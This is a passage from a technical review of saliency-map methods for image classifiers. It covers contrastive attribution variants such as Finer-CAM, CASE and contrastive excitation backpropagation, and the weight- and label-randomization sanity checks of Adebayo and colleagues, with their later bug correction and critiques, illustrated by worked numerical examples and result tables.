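The last row does not change because g cancels: ∇(S_B + g) − ∇(S_A + g) = ∇S_B − ∇S_A. Multiplying this difference by the image (4, 3, 2, 1) gives (12, 9, −6, −9), which adds up to 6, B's lead over A. B's own Grad\*Input map, (8, 12, 6, 1), gives pixels 3 and 4 positive values, although both contribute more to A.

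Grad-CAM has the same weakness. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same term to every VGG-19 logit, equal to ten times the sum of all channels in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. On their example photos, Grad-CAM's maps moved to the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". When they computed the maps from the probabilities instead of the logits, the added term had no effect.

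Lerma and Lucas also show that a shared term doesn't change the training loss, so the loss doesn't penalize it. But they added theirs on purpose, and their experiment doesn't measure how large such terms are in ordinary networks.

A logit's gradient correctly shows what that logit responds to, so Srinivas and Fleuret go too far when they conclude that single logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. But their objection is fair when the gradient is used to explain why one class beat the others. They suggest that Grad maps of ordinary networks look sensible, when they could look like anything, because a logit partly reflects how typical the image is of its class. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to strengthen this property, its gradients became more structured, but its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent. A clear Grad map may therefore show what images of a class look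 like instead of what separates that class from others.

### Differences between logits

The simplest remedy is to start the backward pass with 1 at one logit and −1 at another, which takes no more computation than an ordinary Grad map. *Finer-CAM* (2025) applies this idea to Grad-CAM, taking the channel weights from the gradient of S_c − γS_d, where d is a class similar to c. If the two classes' gradients share a term g, the subtraction leaves (1 − γ)g, so the term cancels completely only when γ is 1. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) also adapts Grad-CAM, using the gradient of a loss to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?"

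If several classes are plausible, we can take the gradient of the probability:

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · (∇S_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇S_s), where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

Suppose a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.6, "malamute" 0.3 and "wolf" 0.1. The map for "husky" is the husky logit's gradient minus 0.75 times malamute's and 0.25 times wolf's. The weights α add to 1, so any term shared by all three gradients cancels. The factor in front changes only the map's overall strength.

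Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). In one experiment, on nine ImageNet networks, they changed each pixel by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the map's sign. As the formulas predict, following the contrastive map raised the class's probability and the networks' accuracy, while following the ordinary Grad map raised the logit.

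In a second, more informative experiment, Eriksson and colleagues trained VGG-16 to recognize bird species and selected photos in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They made Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU, then blurred everything outside either the positive or the negative region. They blurred the same number of pixels for both methods. The table gives the explained species' share of the top two species' combined probability.

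| Species explained | Region kept | Unblurred photo | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most likely | Negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most likely | Positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second most likely | Negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The ordinary map fails in the last row. It marked a region as evidence against the second species, but keeping only that region sharp raised the species' share from 0.288 to 0.402. The contrastive map's negative region lowered the share, as it should.

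Eriksson and colleagues also note that the contrastive maps for the two species were almost complementary. This alone is weak evidence, because the formula makes each map nearly the negative of the other whenever the network assigns almost all the probability to two classes.

### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, let the classes compete for each pixel:

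1. Compute the Grad\*Input map of every class.
2. If a pixel's value for the chosen class is positive, keep it only if no other class gives that pixel a higher value.
3. If the value is negative, keep it only if no other class gives that pixel a lower value.
4. Set all other pixels to 0.

In the small network, the maps (−4, 3, 12, 10) for A and (8, 12, 6, 1) for B become (−4, 0, 12, 10) and (8, 12, 0, 0). Gupta and Arora justify the comparison by noting that Grad\*Input values add up to the logit in a network without biases, so each value is like a vote for a class. VGG-19 has biases, but they found that the sum still rose roughly in line with the logit.

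Competition doesn't fully remove a shared term. After the shift in the small network, A's Grad\*Input map is (12, 39, 52, 38) and the other class's is (24, 48, 46, 29), so competition reduces A's map to (0, 0, 52, 38). A still has the higher value at pixels 3 and 4, but both values are much larger than before the shift, and its negative value at pixel 1 has become 0. The rule is also abrupt, since a pixel that strongly supports the chosen class gets 0 if another class has a slightly higher value there.

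Gupta and Arora designed the method so that its maps would change when random numbers replace a network's weights. On a photo of a bird, randomizing any layer of VGG-19 left the competitive map almost blank, while the bird remained visible in the Grad\*Input map. The competition between classes itself explains much of the blankness. If 1,000 classes had random gradients, the chosen class would win only one or two pixels in a thousand, so a nearly blank map is weak evidence about whether the original map was faithful.

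Gupta and Arora argue that in trained networks, competition leaves enough of the map intact because each class concentrates its values on a few pixels. If two classes each use 20 percent of the pixels, independently, they overlap on only 4 percent, but the pixels used for two dog breeds are unlikely to be independent. Gupta and Arora judged the quality of the maps by eye and found it comparable to that of Grad\*Input. The method needs no extra training, but it computes a gradient for every class, which takes 1,000 backward passes for an ImageNet network.

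### Contrastive propagation

Excitation backpropagation, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, starts with a share of 1 at the chosen class. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their activation times their weight, ignoring negative weights. To make the maps more specific, Zhang and colleagues add a second output unit, such as "non-elephant" for "elephant", which has the class's weights with their signs flipped. They subtract this unit's map from the class's map and set negative values to 0. The method is linear in its starting signal, so they can subtract just below the output and run the rest of the backward pass once.

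In the small network, hidden units 1 and 2 support A and receive 30/35 and 5/35 of A's share. "Non-A" has weights (−1, −1, 2), so its whole share goes to hidden unit 3. Dividing these shares among the pixels gives the following maps.

| Class | Excitation backpropagation | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.11, 0.26, 0.34, 0.29) | (0, 0, 0.34, 0.29) |
| B | (0.22, 0.32, 0.27, 0.19) | (0.22, 0.32, 0, 0) |

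The contrastive maps now differ completely, but the method compares evidence for A with evidence against A. It never uses B's weights, so a term that A and B share does not cancel.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applies the same idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. The method subtracts either the map produced with reversed weights or the map produced by spreading the class's score evenly over all other classes. On photos showing both zebras and elephants, ordinary relevance propagation gave the same map for both classes, while the contrastive versions marked the correct animal for each class.

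The gain is largest in photos that contain more than one class of object. In the pointing game on VGG-16, Rebuffi and colleagues found that adding contrast raised excitation backpropagation's score from 77.5 to 82.1 percent on all photos, and from 57.8 to 67.0 percent on the harder photos, where a second class is present.

Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9 by 9 patch at each map's brightest point with average pixel values. On VGG-16, the class score fell by 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for GuidedBackprop, whose maps hardly depend on the class. The test measures only whether the patch matters to the true class, so a patch that matters equally to every dog breed would score well. It therefore doesn't measure class discriminativeness, which was its purpose.

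Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the underlying problem, because the backward pass still draws all starting signals towards one direction. For one form of relevance propagation on VGG-16, they rescaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to between 0 and 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which measures its total size, was only 0.00037. A contrastive map enlarges this small remainder. For example, the chain of three matrices in the previous section gave maps of (0.45, 0.55) and (0.48, 0.52). Subtracting each from the other and removing negative values gives (0, 0.03) and (0.03, 0). Once these are rescaled for display, the two classes seem to depend on entirely different pixels.

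Contrastive excitation backpropagation allows negative numbers only in the last layer. Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to lose their dependence on the class again if the network has more fully connected layers below it. The pointing-game results show that what remains after the subtraction can still locate an object, but it is unreliable for finer detail. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

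Using a logit difference with GuidedBackprop has the same problem. It works well in the small network, giving (0, 0, 3, 9) for A minus B and (3, 3, 0, 0) for B minus A, because the shared hidden unit's signal cancels before the method drops any negative signals. In a deep network, the starting signal has so little effect on a GuidedBackprop map that changing it is unlikely to help much.

### Changing the weights by one step

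Meta-saliency, which Rebuffi and colleagues propose as an addition to any saliency method, subtracts nothing from the map. It first trains the network for one small step towards the class in question:

θ′ = θ − 2ε · ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x)

Here θ is the weights, ℓ is the training loss for that class, and ε is the step size. The method then makes the map with the new weights θ′, which requires one extra forward and backward pass. Rebuffi and colleagues expected a step towards an absent class, such as "black widow spider" for a photo of a corgi, to disrupt the map for that class. On VGG-16, the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes moved closer to 0 for nearly all methods.

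This improves methods whose maps for different classes were too similar, but it is doubtful that it improves methods such as Grad\*Input at an inner layer, whose maps for the two classes were strongly opposed. That opposition can be correct, but in Rebuffi and colleagues' example the step removed it and left a map that looked more random. The map produced after the step also describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

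### Projecting out the confused classes

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, modifies Grad-CAM:

1. Count the network's errors on a held-out set of photos, and find the three classes it most often confuses with the target class.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit at a convolutional layer, γ_u, and the average gradient of the three confused classes, γ̄.
3. Remove the part of γ_u that points along γ̄: γ⊥ = γ_u − (γ_u · γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄.
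4. Use γ⊥ to weight the layer's channels, add them up, set negative totals to 0 and enlarge the map.

Suppose the layer has two channels, and the target's gradient is (5, 1). The confused classes have gradients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so their average is (1, 1). The dot product of (5, 1) and (1, 1) is 6, and the squared length of (1, 1) is 2. CASE therefore subtracts 6/2 = 3 times (1, 1), which leaves (2, −2), a vector at right angles to the average.

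| Position | Channel values | Grad-CAM, weights (5, 1) | CASE, weights (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

CASE removes the brightest position in the Grad-CAM map, which goes further than a logit difference would. A logit difference subtracts the average gradient once, giving (4, 0). This keeps position 1 and treats channel 2 as neutral, because that channel supports the target and the confused classes equally. CASE instead counts channel 2 as evidence against the target.

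The projection also depends on terms that all classes share. If we lower channel 1's weight by 1 for every class, the probabilities don't change, but the target's gradient becomes (4, 1) and the average becomes (0, 1). CASE now gives (4, 0), and position 1 rises from 0 to 8. The simple difference stays at (4, 0).

CASE passed the class-overlap test on every network, and the overlap changed little with one, five or ten confused classes instead of three. Williamson and colleagues also checked 4,774 maps and found none for which the projection removed almost the whole gradient.

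To test whether this specificity made the maps less faithful, they erased the top 5 percent of pixels in each map and measured how much the class's probability fell.

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | Largest fall among the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.206 (ScoreCAM) |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.125 (LayerCAM and ScoreCAM) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.141 (CASE) |
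| VGG-19 | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.154 (LayerCAM) |

CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network, though the results varied so much between photos that a small difference could have gone unnoticed. On VGG-19, CASE did significantly worse than two variants of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM (ScoreCAM scored 0.147). Williamson and colleagues write that it also did worse than Grad-CAM++, but by their own numbers Grad-CAM++ scored lower than CASE, at 0.102.

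They explain the losses by noting that the evidence separating two classes may not be the evidence that most strongly supports the prediction. For example, erasing a dog's head may lower the probability of every breed, while erasing its ears changes only which breed scores highest. CASE also needs the network's errors on a held-out set and three extra gradients per map. It chooses the confused classes from the network's overall record, so they may not include the class ranked second for a particular photo.

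### Which question the map answers

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2025) sorts explanations by the question a user asks. A pointwise explanation answers "Why husky?", and a contrastive one answers "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Either kind can concern a single class or a group, as in "Why dog?" Fur texture may be a good answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but irrelevant to "Why dog and not cat?" The paper treats Grad-CAM, GuidedBackprop and integrated gradients as pointwise.

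These questions also need different tests. To test a contrast between two classes, Elisha and colleagues erase from 10 to 90 percent of the pixels in order of importance and track the gap between the two probabilities. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, contrastive Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and contrastive integrated gradients scored 13.5 (higher is better). The researchers adapted each method to the question first, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the contrast itself helped.

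A non-contrastive map is the right choice when the question involves evidence that classes share. For example, if a developer suspects that a network recognizes dogs by the lawn, subtracting one breed from another would hide the fault if the lawn supports both breeds equally, because it would cancel out. A contrast between "dog" and "cat" could reveal the fault if the cats in the training photos were mostly indoors.

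The argument about shared terms also applies only to networks that end in a softmax. Some networks compute a separate probability for each object a photo might contain, such as a dog, a cat or a bicycle, using only that object's logit. Adding g to every logit then changes every probability, so the gradient of a single logit does describe how the network reaches that object's probability.

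## Replacing the weights or the labels with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They overwrote the learned weights with random numbers and, separately, trained a second network on shuffled labels.

### Replacing the weights

The main version of the weight-randomization test is cascading randomization, which starts at the output and works down towards the pixels:

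1. Compute the method's map for one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same logit.
3. Replace the next layer's weights as well, compute the map again, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see how much a map depends on that layer alone. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results. Wang and colleagues also mention shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps their values and changes only their arrangement.

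The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, which ranked the correct class among its top five for 93.9 percent of the ImageNet test photos. The researchers randomized it in 17 blocks, including the biases and the batch-normalization values. They also used two small networks, each trained once on MNIST and once on Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. One was the digit classifier with two convolutional layers. The other had only fully connected layers, of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units, and labelled 98.7 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly.

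They compared maps by rank correlation, using both signed and absolute values. For ImageNet photos, they also used SSIM and compared edge directions. The edge comparison divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, measures how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell, and correlates these measurements between the two maps.

The first step of the cascade, randomizing the output layer, is close to a change of class. A logit is a weighted sum of the units below it, so new random weights turn it into the logit of an untrained class. In the small network with four pixels, suppose the random weights for class A are (1, −2, 1), the same as the weights of class B. This repeats the earlier comparison between A and B, in which Grad and Grad\*Input had negative correlations and GuidedBackprop scored +1. We should therefore expect a method that does not depend on the class to be unaffected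 by randomizing the output layer too.

### Shuffling the labels

The label-randomization test compares two networks that have both learned their training images, whereas a network with random weights can't classify anything. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, the network could do this only by memorizing the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.

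The test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses patients from CT scans. If its explanations stayed the same when the diagnoses were assigned at random, they couldn't explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### How each method's maps changed

The table gives the results as the 2018 paper reported them. The two entries marked "unchanged" later turned out to be partly wrong.

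| Method | Random weights, from the output layer down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad\*Input | Looked similar, but the signed correlation fell to about 0 | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| GuidedBackprop | Unchanged | Changed, but still marked most of the digit as positive |
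| Guided Grad-CAM | Unchanged | No separate description |

On Inception v3, the signed correlations for Grad, Grad\*Input and integrated gradients fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and their curves coincided. Visually, the methods behaved quite differently. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, the shape of a junco, a small bird, is still recognizable in the Grad\*Input map after several blocks have been randomized. The absolute correlation, SSIM and the comparison of edge directions matched this visual impression. Randomizing one layer at a time led to the same conclusions.

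The results for Grad-CAM are mixed. Adebayo and colleagues describe its maps as sensitive to the weights, but in their SSIM plot for Inception v3, Grad-CAM, GuidedBackprop and Guided Grad-CAM have the highest similarity between the original and randomized maps. This is likely partly because Grad-CAM enlarges a grid of only 8 by 8 cells in this network. The enlarged maps are smooth nearly everywhere, and SSIM compares them in small windows, which look alike even when the bright regions have moved. Whether Grad-CAM passes the test can therefore depend on the similarity measure.

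In one of the paper's examples, the researchers used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made GuidedBackprop maps of one X-ray before and after replacing all the network's weights with random ones, and the two maps were almost indistinguishable.

In the label test, where the network is trained on shuffled labels, Grad\*Input maps of MNIST digits changed mainly in their signs. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake a map from this network for a legitimate explanation. Gupta and Arora also found that the Grad\*Input map of an AlexNet trained on shuffled MNIST labels still showed a readable 3. When they let the classes compete for each pixel, the 3 disappeared.

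### Why Grad\*Input keeps the look of the input

Grad\*Input multiplies the gradient by the image, which stays the same when the weights change. Two maps made from unrelated gradients therefore still share the image as a factor. In the following example, the image has four black pixels (0) and four white ones (1), and u and v are two unrelated gradients.

| Pixel | Image | u | v | Image × u | Image × v |
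|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| 8 | 1 | −7 | −5 | −7 | −5 |

The gradients have a rank correlation of −0.02, with or without their signs. The two products have a signed correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.86 because both products are zero in the same places. Heat maps of these absolute values would both show the white shape on a dark background.

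Photos contain few pixels that are exactly zero, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree, because the products tend to be large where the photo's values are large. Adebayo and colleagues checked this on ImageNet photos without using a network. They multiplied each photo by two sets of random numbers and compared the results. The photo dominated the product, even when the random numbers changed drastically. If a network's gradient looks like noise, as it often does, its Grad\*Input map may mostly show the photo.

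Each product has the same sign as the gradient, except where the pixel value is negative. New weights scramble the gradient's signs, so the signed correlation drops to zero while the picture stays recognizable.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the input factor by removing it. They used integrated gradients, which multiplies by a similar factor, the difference between the image and the baseline. They randomized an Inception network from the top down, ten times for each layer, and made maps with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half of what it was with the multiplication. The signed rank correlation was close to zero with or without the multiplication once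 the last layer was randomized.

They repeated the label test on MNIST and got the same result. After training on shuffled labels, the maps with the factor still showed the digit, while those without it looked like noise. Their largest comparison averaged only ten photos, so "almost half" is a rough figure, but it is consistent with the experiment with random numbers, which did not use the network.

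The effect disappeared when Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, a transformer they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. BERT turns each word or word piece into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and integrated gradients assigns a value to each number. The researchers added up these values to get one score per word. After they randomized the top layer, the typical cosine similarity between old and new explanations was near zero, with or without the input factor. They attribute this to the lack of visible shapes in embeddings comparable to those in a photo, and to positive and negative values largely canceling when added up for each word. Findings about Grad\*Input on photos may therefore not apply to text.

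Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare maps with and without the input factor to see how much of the structure comes from the input. This is good advice, but multiplying by the input isn't a mistake. Grad\*Input measures contributions relative to zero, so two maps of the same digit should agree on the black background. Users would be wrong, however, to conclude from the outline of a 3 in the map that the network had recognized the 3.

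### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector has no learned weights, so neither randomization test could change its output. That output can still closely resemble a saliency map, and so did the result when Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a photo by its edges. They warn of confirmation bias: a person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may accept it as the reason the network answered "bird", although an edge detector produces the same outline without classifying the image.

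To find out where the edges come from, they analyzed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The filter slides over a grey image, a ReLU removes the negative results, and the output l is the sum of what remains. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_kl a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1, w holds the filter's weights, and a is 1 wherever the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The image affects the gradient only through the pattern of active and inactive positions around each pixel. In a plain area this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge the pattern changes, and so does the value.

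A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the row be (5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1), with an edge in the middle, and let the filter be (1, 1, −3), which nobody has trained. It fits at six positions and gives −5, −5, 7, 3, −1 and −1. Only the third and fourth positions are active, and the gradient is

(0, 0, 1, 2, −2, −3, 0, 0)

The map is zero in both plain areas and nonzero only at the edge. If the filter were also active in plain areas, the pixels there would all have the same nonzero value, and an edge would stand out only if it made the filter inactive at some positions.

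Grad, integrated gradients and GuidedBackprop all produced edges in this one-filter network. The analysis therefore explains why maps of untrained networks show edges, but not why the methods differ in deep networks, where the bird disappears from the Grad map but remains in the GuidedBackprop map. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may hold for many layers. Nie and colleagues' analysis of image recovery explains the difference better.

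Trained networks respond to edges, and a faithful map may well follow some of them, so looking like the output of an edge detector is not necessarily a fault. The evidence against a method is stronger if the edges remain in its maps after the learned weights are replaced with random ones.

### The bug in the GuidedBackprop result

According to the 2018 paper, GuidedBackprop and Guided Grad-CAM showed "no change regardless of model degradation" in every network and dataset. This is hard to reconcile with how the methods work. The last step of GuidedBackprop's backward pass multiplies the signal by the first layer's weights, so replacing those weights should change the map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map, and the paper reported that Grad-CAM maps changed.

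*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (May 2019) reported a contrary result. It compared GuidedBackprop maps from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with random weights, after ordinary training, and after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it. The maps were very different, and the paper concluded that GuidedBackprop does depend on the weights, as Nie and colleagues had found in 2018. It also noted that the web page for the original code contained no code at the time, so there was nothing to check the 2018 result against.

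A year later, Sixt and colleagues found that their own GuidedBackprop maps did not match the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the GuidedBackprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction on their code page. They write that GuidedBackprop is still invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but that its map becomes distorted once the lower layers are randomized. They add that even with all weights randomized, the map looks very much like the input image.

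They consider their overall findings unchanged. This is fair for the higher layers, but it understates the correction, because saying that saliency maps resemble the input is a weaker claim than saying that they don't change. The X-ray example also needs caution, since all of that network's layers were random, including the early ones that the bug affected.

In the small four-pixel network, a map can change and still resemble the input. GuidedBackprop's original map for class A is (1, 3, 6, 10), and the image is (4, 3, 2, 1). Suppose the random output weights are again (1, −2, 1), so only hidden units 1 and 3 contribute to the map.

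| State of the network | GuidedBackprop map | Correlation with the original map | Correlation with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | (1, 3, 6, 10) | +1 | −1 |
| Output weights random | (2, 4, 5, 7) | +1 | −1 |
| All weights random | (4, 1, −1, −2) | −1 | +1 |

In the last row, the new weights of hidden units 1 and 3 are (3, 1, −2, −1) and (1, 0, 1, −1). Both units are active, and the sum of their weights ranks the pixels as the image does. With so few units, this happens by chance, but with hundreds of random filters the sum is reliably close to the image.

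#### What survives in the reruns

Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading test on 200 ImageNet validation photos with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Randomizing the output layer sometimes flipped every sign in a relevance-propagation map, which would have looked like a large change. So they compared each map with both the original map and its negative, and kept the higher SSIM.

Randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 left the GuidedBackprop map unchanged. The methods again fell into two groups. For GuidedBackprop, DeconvNet and most other modified backpropagation methods, the similarity between the original and new maps (SSIM) stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized. Maps from Grad and the other methods that use the true gradient changed when the weights did. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method tested that passed. Results on ResNet-50 showed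 the same two groups. The original finding therefore holds for the upper layers and extends to several methods that the 2018 paper had not singled out.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reached the same conclusion with another run on VGG-16. It treats random weights as a realistic bug, where a developer accidentally resets part of a network before using it. Resetting the higher layers did not visibly or measurably change the GuidedBackprop or DeconvNet maps.

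The paper also compares networks that differ in every layer but have no random layers. For 190 pictures from Fashion MNIST, it compares maps from a network trained on that dataset with maps from networks trained on something else. The table gives the SSIM first and the rank correlation second.

| Second network trained on | Grad | Grad\*Input | GuidedBackprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.70, 0.00 | 0.71, 0.00 | 0.81, 0.51 |
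| Birds and dogs | 0.70, 0.00 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.82, 0.08 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.25 |

If GuidedBackprop ignored the weights completely, it would score close to 1, at least where the two networks have the same structure. Its rank correlations are well below that, which fits the correction, but they are above Grad's in every row, so its maps stay more similar than Grad's when the network changes. The SSIM scores are fairly high for all three methods, so someone comparing Grad or Grad\*Input maps by eye could easily miss that their pixel rankings have nothing in common.

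Wang and colleagues still repeat the uncorrected result in their 2024 review, where they describe GuidedBackprop and Guided Grad-CAM as independent of the model's parameters. For GuidedBackprop, it would be accurate to say that the maps hardly depend on the upper layers.

### What failing and passing the tests mean

If two networks give different answers but a method gives the same map for both, the map can't explain why the answers differ. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails their tests is unsuitable for tasks that depend on what the model learned, such as debugging it or explaining how it relates inputs to outputs. For GuidedBackprop, this conclusion applies to the upper layers, which turn features into a class. Sixt and colleagues say that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain the prediction.

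A map that fails these tests can still be useful. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can be independent of the weights and still reflect the network's architecture. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* cites an experiment in which AlexNet, with random convolutional layers and trained fully connected ones, reached 12 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing among 1,000 classes. Random filters evidently preserve a good deal of useful information about a photo. A map that shows this information isn't wrong about the network, but it can't be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Critics also question how much a failure is due to the method rather than the task, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which GuidedBackprop does as well as Grad.

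Grad\*Input passes the test when the map keeps the signs of its values, but largely fails when the map shows only absolute values, because that heat map looks much the same for a trained and a random network. Using Grad\*Input to check whether a network has learned something therefore requires keeping the signs, and a visible object in the map is not reliable evidence of learning.

Passing the randomization tests proves much less about a saliency method than failing them. If every value in the Grad map were moved 50 pixels to the right, the shifted map would still change whenever the Grad map changes, so it would get practically the same scores in both tests, yet it would mark the wrong pixels on every photo. Random maps would score even better, just as they pass the tests of class discriminativeness. One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, where it was published, called the tests potentially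 useful initial checks, not an ultimate measure of quality.

Developers of new methods still tend to cite a pass as evidence of faithfulness. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) runs the cascading test on its own method, WAM, with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The rank correlation with the original map falls as more layers return to their initial values. The paper introduces the tests as a way to assess faithfulness but concludes only that WAM is sensitive to the model's parameters, which is all the experiment supports.

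## What the randomization tests can and cannot show

Mucsányi and colleagues describe cascading randomization as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. But failing the test counts against a method only if a faithful map would have changed, and passing counts in its favour only if the new weights caused the change. Critics of the test have questioned both assumptions.

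### Signs and scales

The first objection came in June 2018, when Sundararajan and Taly replied to an early paper by Adebayo and colleagues which reported that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. They attributed the finding to two choices in the analysis. It ignored the signs of the attributions, and for integrated gradients it included pixels that matched the baseline. Those pixels always have an attribution of zero, and the shared zeros raise the absolute correlation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that integrated gradients fails the cascading test when signs are ignored but passes when they are kept.

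*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which followed in October, gives both signed and absolute correlations. This answers much of the objection, although the absolute score still matters for programs that don't display signs.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem, the scaling of the maps. SSIM compares actual values, so researchers first bring the maps to a common range. The original code did this using each map's minimum and maximum, which can change what a map means. The small network's Grad map for class B, (2, 4, 3, 1), becomes (0.33, 1, 0.67, 0), as if pixel 4 had no effect. A single pixel can also distort the scaling. Suppose a map of 50,000 pixels has a root mean square of 1, and its largest value rises from 4 to 40. Dividing by the maximum now makes every other pixel ten times fainter, although only one pixel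 changed. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square instead, which rises by less than 2 percent in this example. Their scaling also keeps zero at zero. Rank correlation avoids the problem because neither kind of scaling changes the order of the pixels.

### When the picture contains only one thing to mark

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may preserve the digit well enough for a map to show it, and the correct map for a trained network may show it too. The two maps then agree even if the method is faithful. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), and add that many ImageNet photos also show a single, centred object.

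They treat the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. To remove its influence, they average over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. Suppose the first task is to name digits, all shown whole, and the second is to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half erased, where half of the images are erased. If both tasks are equally common, a whole digit comes from the first with probability 2/3 and from the second with probability 1/3. On the first task, GuidedBackprop's maps for the trained network hardly differ from its maps for the random network. If they differ clearly on the second, Λ is not zero and the method does depend on the network.

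Yona and Greenfeld tried this task and two others.

| Images | What the network had to decide | Result for both Grad and GuidedBackprop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole digits and digits without their bottom half | Whether the bottom half was missing | On whole digits, the maps differed clearly from those of a random network |
| Digits, some with an added rectangle or circle | In one network, which shape; in another, which digit | Each network's maps marked the object it needed |
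| Pairs of small ImageNet photos, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photo from the first of two groups | After training on the pairs, the maps marked only the espresso |

In the last experiment, a ResNet-18 with random weights and one trained only on ordinary ImageNet photos both gave maps that marked the two photos in the pair. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer Grad to GuidedBackprop.

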